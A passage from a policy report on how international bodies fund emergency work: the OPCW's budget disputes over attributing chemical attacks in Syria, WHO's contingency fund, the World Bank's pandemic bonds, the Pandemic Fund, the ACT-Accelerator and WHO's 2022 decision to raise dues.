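The OPCW's regular budget was €67.8 million in 2017. It was probably about the same in 2013 and 2014, since members usually allowed almost no nominal growth. On that basis, the two OPCW funds raised the equivalent of about 84% of a year's regular budget. But the OPCW passed most of this money on to companies that destroyed chemicals. The inspection fund, which paid for the OPCW's own extra work, came to less than 10% of a year's regular budget.

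### Four bodies with different tasks

Syria's declaration turned out to be incomplete, and chemical attacks continued. The OPCW and the UN set up four bodies to deal with these problems:

- The Declaration Assessment Team, which began work in 2014, checked whether Syria had declared all its weapons and sites.
- The Fact-Finding Mission establishes whether someone used a toxic chemical as a weapon in a reported attack. It does not say who did it.
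- The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together from 2015, tried to identify the attackers.
- The Investigation and Identification Team has done that job within the OPCW since members voted for it in June 2018.

The first two relied partly on gifts to the OPCW's Trust Fund for Syria Missions. North Press' *Sweden contributes 2 million Krona to OPCW mission in Syria* reports that Sweden's gift, about €180,000, was for eliminating the weapons programme and establishing the facts of alleged attacks. Other gifts ranged from Monaco's €70,000 over 2016–2022 to France's €1 million in 2021. The regular budget probably covered much of the cost of permanent staff. In 2018 members encouraged the OPCW to move all its core activities gradually into the regular budget, which suggests that some still depended on donors.

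Russia agreed to the joint UN–OPCW investigation in 2015, but turned against it as the investigators' reports blamed the Syrian military. In November 2017, Russia vetoed an extension in the Security Council (Sanders-Zakre, 2019, *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference*). The investigation needed the Council's approval to continue, so it could not survive on funding from other governments, however willing they were to pay.

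In June 2018 a special session of the OPCW's Conference, where every member has a vote and none has a veto, gave the organization the power to name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Supporters wanted all members to pay for the new investigation team through the regular budget.

### What attribution cost

The 2019 budget included about €2.1 million for this work, roughly 3% of the previous year's total. OPCW (2018) shows a net rise of €1.42 million for the OPCW's normal programmes, mostly for verification, and a one-off €677,750 for computer systems. The money for computer systems came from cash left over from 2016, so members did not pay higher dues for it. The OPCW created ten posts, most of them for the new team or its support, and cut four elsewhere.

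The increase also needed an exception to zero nominal growth. Members agreed that future budgets for normal programmes should not exceed the 2018 level of €66.8 million, but allowed temporary extra money for attribution, a new political priority, in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The secretariat had argued for at least zero real growth across the whole budget because it could not keep absorbing price increases, but members did not accept this argument.

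### The votes

Before 2018, the OPCW's members had always agreed on the budget by consensus, without a vote. The 41-member Executive Council, which prepares the budget, held the October 2018 votes, and the full Conference held the others. The 2018 figures come from McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a chapter published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and the 2019 figures come from Daily Sabah (2019).

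| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Power to name perpetrators | 82 | 24 | 26 | Adopted |
| October 2018 | Draft budget for 2019 | 27 | 5 | 8 | Failed |
| October 2018 | Russia's alternative on the budget | 6 | 21 | 13 | Failed |
| November 2018 | Russian-Chinese plan for a working group to review the new powers | 30 | 82 | 31 | Failed |
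| November 2018 | Budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 | 18 | Adopted |
| November 2018 | Special fund for attribution computer systems | 94 | 26 | 23 | Adopted |
| November 2019 | Budget for 2020 | 106 | 19 | | Adopted |

The draft budget fell one vote short in the Council, where it needed the support of two-thirds of all 41 members. In November the Conference rejected three Russian and Iranian amendments, some of which targeted funding for attribution.

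Russia argued that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against states, and that blaming a state for an attack was part of that power. Iran argued that the Convention did not give the OPCW the right to assign responsibility. Supporters replied that attribution fell within the Convention. The dispute mattered to the budget because dues are compulsory, so opponents would have to pay for work they considered unlawful.

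Russia's delegate, Georgy Kalamanov, denied trying to "kill" the budget and said his country wanted a version that everyone could accept. The dispute was over 3% of the OPCW's spending, but a failed budget could have left the entire organization unable to operate. The 2020 budget of almost €71 million, which included the attribution team, passed with seven more votes in favour and eight fewer against than the previous year's budget.

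### Whether donor money makes attribution partisan

Critics can easily dismiss an investigation that depends on one side's money, even if the donors never influence its findings. Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Monaco, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom have all given to the Syria missions fund, and all eight voted for the June 2018 decision. France signed its €1 million gift in May 2021, the month after OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights. In 2018, several governments also pledged money specifically for attribution, according to Arms Control Association's *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*.

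Defenders of donor funding can answer that neutral money may not be available. Russia ended the joint investigation, and states that oppose naming perpetrators are unlikely to fund efforts to do so. If investigators could accept money only from donors on both sides of the dispute, the states under suspicion could stop the work by refusing to pay.

In 2019, the OPCW funded its attribution team mainly from the regular budget, which comes from member states' dues. This weakens both the argument that the OPCW had to depend on friendly donors and the argument that contested work would go unfunded. Russia still opposed the budget because it included this work.

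The 2013–2014 mission also suggests that the task matters more than who funds it. Most of the money came from Japan, the EU, Canada and other Western governments, but Russia also contributed and helped guard the ships because it had helped negotiate the plan.

Still, the source of the money affects how credible the work is to governments that haven't taken a side. A team funded by dues can point to the 99 states that voted for its budget, rather than to a few allied donors. But using dues puts the whole budget at risk, which gifts would have avoided. Dues seem the better choice for a small, permanent investigative team as long as supporters have a comfortable majority, with gifts paying for travel, equipment and laboratory work, which vary from year to year.

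Russia's complaints now extend to the OPCW's governing body, the Executive Council. Russia lost its seat there in 2023 and failed to regain it in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The TASS article *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* reports the Russian envoy's claim that states with shared military and political interests hold more than a third of the seats. If so, they could block a draft budget in the Council, as a minority did in October 2018.

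### After the fall of Assad

The fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 gave the OPCW access to sites and people that it had lacked for years. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the organization had information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, 2026) reports that by May 2026 OPCW teams had visited more than 20 of them and collected 19 samples. The teams had also found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets.

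Since June 2025, a single Office of Special Missions has handled declaration work, fact-finding and attribution. This may save money, but it could make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a donation for work in Syria pays for finding chemical weapons or identifying who used them.

In June 2026 Syria corrected its declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions that the old government had hidden, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA's *إسبانيا تقدم 300 ألف يورو لدعم عمل منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية في سوريا*. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July. In August Syria began its first destruction of chemical weapons under OPCW supervision since 2014.

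The cost of the work is still unclear. In November 2025 the OPCW sent members an assessment of what Syria and the missions needed, including protective equipment, experts, training, storage and transport, but its summary of the assessment gives no price. The 2013 experience is a reason for caution about early figures. The first estimates, of €7 million to €9 million, covered inspections, and the destruction fund alone later received more than €50 million. However, the OPCW had an estimate of Syria's stockpile in 2013, about 1,000 tonnes, whereas the amount left in 2024 was unknown.

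These are the larger gifts since Assad's fall:

| Donor | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £2.8 million (about €3.2 million) | December 2024 to November 2025 |
| Germany | €2 million | 15 December 2025 |
| European Union | €4.45 million, partly for Ukraine | 17 December 2025 |
| United Kingdom | €585,000 | September 2026 |
| Denmark | More than €800,000 | November 2026 |
| Spain | €300,000 | November 2026 |
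| Germany | €1.4 million | November 2026 |

The UK figure for the first year comes from the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, in which the UK also promised a further multi-million-pound effort for destruction led by Syria. Germany's first contribution appears in *Germany supports OPCW with voluntary contribution for the trust funds* (2025), published by its Permanent Representation to the OPCW. The New Region's *EU bolsters OPCW efforts to dismantle Assad-era chemical weapons in Syria* (2025) reports the EU's contribution, which is also meant to help expose the use of chemical weapons in the war in Ukraine. SANA reported the other 2026 contributions.

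The contributions total about €12.7 million over nearly two years, a fifth of what the three funds received in less than one year after Ghouta. The new work is at an earlier stage, and the discovery of hidden weapons has had less political force than a mass killing on video. Donors may also be waiting for a cost estimate.

### Unpaid dues in 2026

By late 2026 the bigger threat to the work in Syria was a shortfall in the OPCW's regular budget. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported on 23 November that the organization was short of a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. According to the chemical weapons expert Greg Koblentz, the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution for the year as of October. That left €13.6 million unpaid, about two-thirds of the gap.

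The OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve. Its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December while the organization revised its plans for 2027. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that the pause would include deployments to Syria, which are partly funded by donations.

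Between September and November, governments gave about €3.1 million earmarked for the Syria missions, equal to 15% of the shortfall. This money can help pay for a team's trip, but the OPCW still needs dues to pay the staff and run the headquarters that support it. In June 2025, the United States had itself echoed calls for financial contributions to the work in Syria, according to the United Nations. The OPCW's annual Conference opened on the day of Deutsch's report, with changes to the 2027 budget on its agenda.

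## Emergency funds created after Ebola and COVID-19

Donors pay into an emergency fund before they know where the next crisis will be, whereas the OPCW had to appeal for money after the attack on Ghouta. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 in West Africa and again after COVID-19, governments backed one fund that holds cash, one that bought insurance and one that makes grants to help countries prepare. A large fundraising campaign for COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments, by contrast, had to collect its money during the pandemic.

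### WHO's cash fund

WHO first appealed for money to fight Ebola on 27 March 2014. Donors gave $7.0 million in response to that appeal and a second in April, but processing delays kept WHO from using the money until 5 June, ten weeks after the first appeal. Most of it came with tight conditions, so WHO could not easily redirect it as the outbreak changed. The director-general described these problems in WHO's *2014 Ebola virus disease outbreak and follow-up to the special session* (2015), a proposal for a new emergency fund.

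WHO had set up emergency funds before. It created one in 1954 and last used it in 1977. Another, created after the 2009 influenza pandemic, had $86,000 left at the end of 2014. In 2011 a review committee recommended a fund of at least $100 million, but member states decided to rely on WHO's ordinary budget instead.

The World Health Assembly, where every WHO member has a vote, approved the Contingency Fund for Emergencies in May 2015 with a target of $100 million. It was to pay for up to three months of work in the field and to run at first as a two-year pilot, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly gives WHO green light* (2015). (PAHO is WHO's regional office for the Americas.)

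Dues would have suited the fund well, but members told WHO they would struggle to agree on a substantial increase, so the fund relies on voluntary contributions. The dues increase that members agreed to in 2022 was for WHO's budget as a whole.

WHO decides when to release the money. The 2015 proposal let the director-general or a delegate draw on the fund for any emergency that WHO graded 2 or above for severity. WHO can therefore use the money without first declaring a public health emergency of international concern, its formal alert for outbreaks that threaten several countries. The fund can pay for staff, travel and supplies, but the proposal excluded bulk stockpiles and large research projects.

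This lets the fund release money quickly. In 2020, WHO released 90% of allocations of up to $500,000 within 24 hours, and 75% of all allocations within 72 hours, according to WHO's *2020 Annual report* (2021). It released $8.9 million for COVID-19 in January and early February that year, while other money for the response was still scarce. When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026, WHO released $500,000 two days before it declared an international emergency and another $3.4 million two days after the declaration, according to WHO's *Allocations* (2026).

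### Whether donors refilled it

The founders meant the fund to be replenished after each use. WHO would lend its offices money for the first weeks of a response and appeal to donors, then charge the early costs to their donations and return the money to the fund. This works only if donors give enough and allow WHO to charge them for costs it has already paid. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, for example, lets WHO backdate a project by up to six weeks, which allowed WHO to recover everything it had released from the fund after a cyclone in Vanuatu in 2020.

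Most releases were not refunded in full. WHO's refund rate was between 33% and 49% every year from 2016 to 2020. These refunds seem to include money that WHO released but did not spend, so donors probably repaid even less.

The share of its money that the fund recovered depended heavily on how much attention the emergency received. By April 2021 the fund had recovered 98% of the $12.9 million it released for COVID-19 in 2020. It had recovered 20% of the $17.0 million for Ebola in North Kivu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, and 10% of the $5.3 million for a separate Ebola outbreak in the same country. Without COVID-19, the overall recovery rate for 2020 would have been about 16% instead of 40%, though WHO had not yet settled the accounts for two other emergencies.

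If a share *r* of every release comes back, a fund of size *F* can release *F* ÷ (1 − *r*) in total before it needs new donations. A $100 million fund can therefore release $125 million at a refund rate of 20%, about $167 million at 40%, and $5 billion at 98%. A revolving fund is close to self-sustaining for famous emergencies, which have high refund rates, but needs constant donations for obscure ones.

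The Ebola outbreak in North Kivu also changed what the fund was used for. The outbreak began in 2018, and WHO was still using the fund to cover gaps in the response in 2020, long after the early weeks. The external auditor found that this was outside the fund's scope but accepted WHO's explanation that the circumstances were exceptional. WHO could hardly have stopped responding to Ebola because of the fund's rules, but the money it spent this way was unavailable for the next outbreak.

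New donations have not made up the difference. The table covers four years, with amounts in millions of dollars. WHO lists the donations by donor, and WHO's *Contingency fund for emergencies* gives the releases for 2022.

| Year | Gifts received | Released | Gifts as share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 22.8 | 43.8 | 52% |
| 2022 | 80.0 | About 88 | 91% |
| 2024 | 22.0 | 51.5 | 43% |
| 2025 | 10.6 | 29.6 | 36% |

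Between 2015 and 2025, donors gave $353 million. Germany provided 39% of it, and Germany, the United States, Japan and Norway together provided 70%. Contributions peaked in 2022, mainly because of a $50.0 million gift from the United States, its only one in those eleven years.

The fund entered 2026 with $19.5 million, a fifth of its target, according to Cullinan's *Grim Warning of Dwindling Funds for Emergencies as States Vote on Attacks* (2026). The two Ebola releases in May equalled a fifth of that balance. WHO called the balance "critically low" in July. By 16 November, donors had given or pledged another $19.5 million, according to WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)* (2026). That is nearly twice the 2025 total but less than WHO released in each of the other years in the table.

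### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016 to help the poorest countries respond to large outbreaks that crossed borders. The facility had a cash window and an insurance window. The insurance was the new idea, and it worked like this:

1. In 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of bonds to investors and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, contracts in which reinsurers take on the same risk. Public money paid for the cover.
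2. A modelling company, AIR Worldwide, compared outbreaks with conditions written into the contracts. These concerned the size, spread and growth of an outbreak, and an outbreak had to meet all seven of them, as Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, explains.
3. If an outbreak met them, investors lost some or all of their money, which went to the facility. Otherwise they got it back when the bonds matured.
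4. A steering body then divided the payout among countries. It could also pay approved organizations such as WHO and UNICEF directly.

This kind of insurance, called parametric insurance, pays when measurements cross a threshold, so nobody has to prove a loss. Investors can price the risk because the rules are fixed in advance, but a threshold that suits them may be too high to help stop an outbreak early.

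The amount also depended on the disease. The riskier Class B layer could lose everything to a coronavirus, whereas the larger Class A layer could lose at most a sixth. Artemis, a trade publication on this market, gives the breakdown, in millions of dollars:

| Layer | Cover | Share lost to COVID-19 | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A bonds | 225 | 16.67% | 37.5 |
| Class A swaps | 50 | 16.67% | 8.3 |
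| Class B bonds | 95 | 100% | 95.0 |
| Class B swaps | 55 | 100% | 55.0 |
| Total | 425 | 46% | 195.8 |

The payout was the maximum the contracts allowed for a coronavirus, but it took months to arrive. Days in this table are counted from 31 December 2019, when WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | The pandemic meets all the conditions | 91 |
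| 17 April | AIR Worldwide confirms this | 108 |
| 27 April | The steering body allocates the money to 64 countries | 118 |
| 15 May | The payout is due | 136 |

The first date comes from Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds* and the last from The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020). About six weeks of the delay came after the pandemic had met the conditions for a payout.

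Critics objected mainly to the delay. The Wall Street Journal reports that some disaster aid specialists criticized the bonds because their conditions took so long to meet. Money for laboratories and contact tracing is most useful while an outbreak is small, but the bonds could pay out only after an outbreak had grown and spread. They still had their full original value when COVID-19 triggered them, so they had paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak in North Kivu, for which WHO was struggling to find donors.

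Critics also objected to the cost, because public money pays for the insurance even when there is no payout. Suppose $100 million of cover costs $10 million a year. If no outbreak meets the conditions for ten years, donors have spent $100 million and have nothing left, whereas a cash fund would still hold that money. Insurance is cheaper for donors only if payouts come often enough, and investors would not sell it unless they expected to make a profit on average.

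The World Bank defended the facility as an addition to much larger help from itself and others. Its *Fact Sheet* (2020) also points out that the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's total, when the pandemic met the conditions for a payout. By that measure, the money came early for the countries it was meant to help. But poor countries were doing little testing in March 2020, so they probably had many more cases. The payout also took another six weeks.

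The facility is easier to defend on cost. Meenan notes that the payout exceeded all the public money put into it. Donors got good value because a pandemic struck within three years, which nobody could have counted on in 2017. Because of the insurance, the Bank also did not have to ask donors for this money in the spring of 2020, when they were borrowing heavily to rescue their own economies.

The $195.84 million payout was still small for its purpose, averaging about $3 million for each of the 64 countries. The facility closed on 30 April 2021.

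### The Pandemic Fund

Governments and foundations launched the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, in 2022. It makes grants for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in low- and middle-income countries, so it mainly pays for preparation rather than response. It began with $1.4 billion in pledges, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*, while campaigners put the need at $10.5 billion. They usually describe that as an annual gap, in which case the launch pledges would cover about seven weeks of it.

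In 2024 the Pandemic Fund asked donors for at least $2 billion more. By the end of its pledging event in Brazil it had pledges of $982 million, or 49%, and expected more, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*. By 30 June 2025 donors had contributed $2,255 million since the launch and pledged another $417 million, according to the World Bank's *PPPR Trustee Report* (2025). That total is about $1.3 billion more than the launch pledges, so the fund was almost certainly still short of its $2 billion target. Since the launch, the total averages a little under $1 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of the need.

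Countries apply to the Pandemic Fund for grants in rounds. The fund awarded $885 million in the first two rounds combined and $499.6 million in the third, in February 2026. In total, it has backed 67 projects covering 128 countries. Requests came to more than six times the money available, according to the fund's *2nd Progress Report Executive Summary* (2026).

The fund also reports that its grants have brought in more than $10 billion from governments and other donors. This figure is hard to interpret because a government may count spending it would have made anyway.

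The grants take time to reach countries. In June 2025 the fund held $1,615 million, of which only $975 million was available for new grants. Most of the other $640 million was probably set aside for approved projects that had not yet drawn it. If so, most of the $885 million awarded in the first two rounds was still in the account. The third round then used about half of the $975 million.

Priya Basu, who runs the fund, says that "preparedness cannot be built in the moment of crisis." Rwanda's experience supports her argument. Its prime minister credits the ordinary health system with bringing a 2024 outbreak of Marburg, a virus related to Ebola, under control within three months (KT Press, *Rwanda Uses Marburg Experience to Make Case for Pandemic Preparedness*, 2026). This is better evidence for preparation in general than for the fund, since Rwanda had built much of that system over many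 years.

The Pandemic Fund can also provide money quickly in an emergency. In September 2024, about five weeks after WHO declared an international emergency over mpox, it approved $128.9 million for ten affected countries. In 2026, it offered up to $220.6 million about two weeks after WHO's Ebola declaration, according to allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026).

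But up to $175.7 million of the Ebola package, or 80%, came from redirecting projects the fund was already paying for, and the rest came from speeding up projects in preparation. Like the IAEA's transfer to nuclear safety after Fukushima, redirecting money is quick but may delay other work, such as laboratories or training. The countries also had to request the money first. Zawya's *Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) Welcomes Pandemic Fund's* (2026) reports that Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, welcomed the package as support for a six-month response plan that it and WHO had priced at $465 million.

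### Splitting the bill for COVID-19

WHO, the European Commission, France and the Gates Foundation launched the Access to COVID-19 Tools (ACT) Accelerator in April 2020. It brought together the international agencies buying and distributing vaccines, tests, treatments and protective equipment. Donors paid the agencies rather than a single new fund. Before the G7 summit in Cornwall in June 2021, the Accelerator was $18.1 billion short, according to Devex's *ACT-Accelerator calls on G-7 to pay their fair share*.

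To share the cost, ACT-A's finance group calculated a "fair share" for each richer country, based mainly on its national income and openness to trade. Like ICAO's suggested contributions, these payments were voluntary. According to Devex's *ACT-A asks 55 countries for $16B amid significant underfunding*, only Germany, Canada, Sweden, Norway, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait met their shares in 2020–2021. Another 14 countries gave 5% or less of theirs, and 20 gave nothing.

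The campaign still raised nearly $19 billion in 2021, far more than any of the emergency funds has ever held. For the 2021–2022 budget it asked 55 countries for $16 billion, using a formula that now added a 20% buffer for countries that would not pay. The buffer could make up for at most a sixth of the request going unpaid, which was too little. On 3 October 2022, public donors were still $10.9 billion short for that year, according to Focus 2030 (2022), a French advocacy group. If that gap refers to the $16 billion request, governments had paid or promised only about a third of it.

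ICAO had received 70% of the money it suggested for aviation security, although most of its members gave nothing. It asked for about $5 million a year, which a few willing governments could nearly cover. The ACT-Accelerator needed thousands of times as much, and only a few economies were large enough to fill the gap when others refused. The organizers ended the joint campaign over the following months.

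### Speed and size

The table compares the designs. Its percentages measure slightly different things, because a cash balance, an insurance contract and a pledge are not equally certain.

| Fund | Design | Target | Money available | Fill rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency Fund for Emergencies | Cash held in advance | $100 million balance | $19.5 million at the start of 2026 | 20% | Usually 1 to 3 days |
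| Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility | Insurance | $425 million of cover | $195.8 million for COVID-19 | 46% | 136 days to the payout date |
| Pandemic Fund | Repeated fundraising | $2 billion in 2024 | $982 million after the pledging event | 49% | 2 to 5 weeks to a decision in an emergency |
| ACT-Accelerator | Repeated fundraising | $16 billion for 2021–2022 | About $5 billion by October 2022 | About 32% | As donors paid |

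Cash reserves are the fastest source of emergency money, but large sums for COVID-19 came only after the disaster was obvious to the people paying. WHO's first releases from its contingency fund came to $8.9 million, and the World Bank's pandemic insurance later paid about $196 million. The ACT-Accelerator raised far more, but it had to ask governments for money repeatedly during the pandemic.

Insurance is the most reliable design once an outbreak meets the conditions, because investors can't change their minds the way donors can. Its weakness is the trigger, but a lower threshold would have made the cover more expensive. The cheapest fix would have been to shorten the six-week wait between meeting the conditions and paying. The money would then have arrived in early April 2020, though WHO's fund would still have been about two months faster.

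A sensible arrangement might combine cash for the first days, insurance for the next months and appeals for the rest. The World Bank's facility had both a cash window and an insurance window. WHO's fund was meant to cover only the period until donors answered an appeal, but in practice it has had to replace money that appeals failed to raise, which is partly why it is so low.

### Why funds empty between crises

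Donors have the strongest reason to give during an emergency and the weakest once it is over. If a government pays into a fund and an outbreak then stops at 20 cases, few voters will notice. Other countries benefit equally whether or not they paid, so each government has a reason to let others pay.

A major crisis can also drain an emergency fund. Donations to WHO's fund fell from $53.9 million in 2019 to $22.8 million in 2020, the first year of COVID-19, while WHO had to release $43.8 million from it. WHO suggested that donors had concentrated on the pandemic response itself.

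Relying on a few large donors also makes a fund fragile. Germany gave WHO's fund $23.3 million in 2023, $10.6 million in 2024 and $0.1 million in 2025, as rich countries cut foreign aid. It gave $2.3 million in 2026. When the fund was starting, a Lancet article excerpted in Medicus Mundi's *Who should finance WHO's work on emergencies?* doubted that WHO could still count on large voluntary contributions when aid budgets were already under pressure.

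To protect the fund, WHO suggested in 2015 that donors sign agreements lasting 10 to 20 years, which would guarantee an income it could borrow against in a catastrophe. It also suggested that donors could keep their money at home and release it on agreed conditions. Since then, donors seem to have decided year by year whether to give, and Germany is the only one that gave every year from 2015 to 2025.

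The fund's low balance is a problem because donations have not risen to match spending. If they had, a low balance could simply mean that the money was being put to use. Instead, WHO has to ration it, and releases fell from about $88 million in 2022 to $29.6 million in 2025, a year in which WHO responded to 50 emergencies. The committee that oversees WHO's emergency work warned in 2026 that the organization had cut its emergency staff after the 2008 recession, and that this badly hurt its response when Ebola reached West Africa.

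## WHO's 2022 decision to raise membership dues

In 2015, WHO's members would not pay for its new contingency fund through dues. In 2022, with COVID-19 still spreading, they agreed to raise their dues to half of WHO's core budget. They acted much sooner after the crisis than the members of the IAEA or ICAO had, and they committed, at least in principle, to several successive increases. The United States, the largest payer, later left WHO and also cited the pandemic.

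### The starting point

WHO's members approve a programme budget every two years. Its largest part is the base budget, usually called the core budget, which pays for ordinary work at headquarters and in the regional and country offices. The other parts cover emergency operations, polio eradication and special programmes that WHO runs with other institutions.

To reach the 2022 target of 50% of WHO's base budget, dues had to grow to about 2.3 times their old level. According to WHO's *Sustainable financing* (2022), dues of $956.9 million for 2022–2023 equalled 22% of that biennium's base budget. PAHO's *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO* (2022) gives a starting point of 16%, which would make the increase look like a tripling, but that figure is a share of the whole programme budget for 2020–2021, not of the base budget alone.

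The Ebola epidemic had done little to raise dues. The only increase usually reported for the years after it was 3%, in 2017. If dues then stayed level until 2022, that increase was worth about $28 million over two years, or 0.6% of the 2022–2023 base budget. WHO also started an internal reform programme in 2017, through which it identified its dependence on a few donors as a major problem (WHO, 2025).

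### How members reached agreement

In January 2021, about a year into the pandemic, WHO's Executive Board set up a working group of member states on sustainable financing. Björn Kümmel of Germany's health ministry chaired it. Cullinan and Heilprin (2022), in *WHO Financing Reform Overwhelmingly Backed*, report that people had told him the job was "un-doable". The group missed its January 2022 deadline because members disagreed, partly over the 50% target. The Board gave it more time, and the group agreed on its recommendations in late April. The World Health Assembly adopted them in full on 24 May.

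The group argued that governments could not keep giving WHO more work than they were willing to pay for. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, added that every dollar invested in WHO returned $35. That figure came from WHO's own investment case and covers all of WHO's work, so it is weak evidence for the benefit of replacing gifts with dues.

The United States, which paid 22% of the dues, insisted most strongly that they should not rise without reform. The working group also acknowledged that the pandemic had left many governments short of money and that some might struggle to pay what they already owed.

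The agreement dealt with these objections by postponing the commitment. The Assembly did not raise dues in 2022 but asked WHO's secretariat to propose increases in the ordinary budget rounds. It described the 50% as an "aspiration" for 2030–2031, or 2028–2029 if possible. Each increase would need its own vote. With its first proposal, the secretariat had to submit a plan to reform budgeting, finance, governance and accountability, and members would check progress on the plan before agreeing to any further increase.

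The group also tied the target to the 2022–2023 base budget, so governments knew in advance that the final bill would be $2,182 million per biennium, regardless of how much WHO's budget grew after 2023. Global health experts called the decision historic, according to Devex's *Countries agreed to sustainable financing for WHO. What's next?*, although the first vote on actual funding was still a year away.

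### Two increases of 20%

Members approved the first increase in 2023 and the second in 2025. The table compares them with the path the working group had outlined, in millions of dollars per biennium. The percentages are shares of the 2022–2023 base budget.

| Biennium | Working group's sketch | Share | Approved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 956.9 | 22% | 956.9 | 22% |
| 2024–2025 | 1,148.3 | 26% | 1,148.3 | 26% |
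| 2026–2027 | 1,550.2 | 36% | 1,377.9 | 32% |
| 2028–2029 | 2,182 | 50% | No vote yet | |

Two successive 20% increases raise dues by 44% in total (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). The working group had outlined a second increase of 35%, so dues were already below its path after the second increase.

WHO's members adopted the plan to raise dues 29 months after the first Wuhan reports at the end of 2019 and approved the first increase after about 41 months. The higher dues first became payable in January 2024, four years after the reports.

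The second increase was harder to win. In February 2025, weeks after the United States announced that it was leaving, some governments on the Executive Board opposed or questioned it, and China was among the doubters, according to Health Policy Watch. China had a particular reason to hesitate. The UN had just adopted a new scale of dues, which raised China's share at WHO from 15.3% to 20.0%, so the 20% increase came on top of a larger share. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025) gives draft figures for each member, shown here in millions of dollars a year:

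| Member | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87.6 | 137.8 | +57% |
| Japan | 46.1 | 47.7 | +4% |
| Germany | 35.1 | 39.2 | +12% |
| United Kingdom | 25.1 | 27.5 | +9% |
| France | 24.8 | 26.6 | +7% |
| Brazil | 11.6 | 9.7 | −16% |
| All members except the United States | 447.8 | 537.4 | +20% |

Members other than the United States would pay $89.6 million more a year, of which China would pay $50.2 million, or 56%. Dues would rise little for several rich countries because their assessed share fell. This may help explain why members approved the increase while those countries were cutting foreign aid.

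The Assembly's budget committee approved the increase on 20 May 2025 without objection. Anderson (2025), in *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*, reports that WHO had made deep cuts to its budget partly to secure the votes. Sceptical governments wanted more efficiency and clearer accounts of spending. Chakamba (2025), in *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years*, reports that some also asked WHO to refuse new unfunded tasks.

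### The American withdrawal

President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO on 20 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. He accused WHO of mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and giving in to political pressure from some members. The pandemic that had persuaded most governments to pay more thus also gave the largest payer its main reason to leave. The reforms that the previous administration's negotiators had demanded in 2022 did not prevent the withdrawal.

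WHO could have divided the missing American share, 22% of dues, among the other members, but their dues would then have risen by about 54% instead of 20%. It chose to plan on a smaller income, which it called the "78% model". Estimates of the second increase differ because some include the American share. Devex's *WHO pleads for 20% funding increase as some countries push back* gives $229.6 million over two years with that share included, while Chakamba's figure of about $180 million excludes it.

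The secretariat originally proposed a base budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–2027. Its first revision, in February 2025, lowered this to $4.9 billion, as Dawn's *WHO proposes budget cut after US exit, defends its work* reports. In May, members approved $4.2 billion, 21% less than the original proposal. But that proposal included growth that members had never approved. The approved budget was 14% below the 2024–2025 base budget of about $4.9 billion.

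Headquarters lost nearly a quarter of its budget and the regional offices lost 14%, with the largest cut, $153 million, in the African region. Members tried to protect the country offices, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). Tedros planned to cut the senior management team from 14 people to 7 and the number of departments from 76 to 34, according to Swissinfo's *WHO members agree to 20% rise in mandatory contributions*.

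WHO also cut its staff from 9,401 at the start of 2025 to 8,569 later that year, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap Financial Crunch Affected Mandates and Future Leadership* and 林's (2026) *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*. In January 2026, Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization* reported that about a quarter of the staff would be gone by the middle of that year. WHO stopped leading some clinical trials on tuberculosis and newborn health, and handed some logistics work to other organizations.

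Earmarking made the shortage worse. In May 2025 WHO was $210 million short of its approved budget, but it forecast an operating deficit of $581 million, including $317 million for salaries. Most of the available money was earmarked, so managers could not use it to pay staff whose own funding had run out.

### The investment round

The 2022 agreement also asked WHO to consider regular fundraising campaigns for voluntary contributions. WHO launched its first "investment round" in 2024 to raise more flexible contributions for 2025–2028. At an event on the day of the dues vote, governments and foundations promised another $170 million. Sweden offered €12 million without conditions, and Tanzania doubled its pledge to $1 million. Dozens of countries made their first voluntary contributions to WHO during the campaign.

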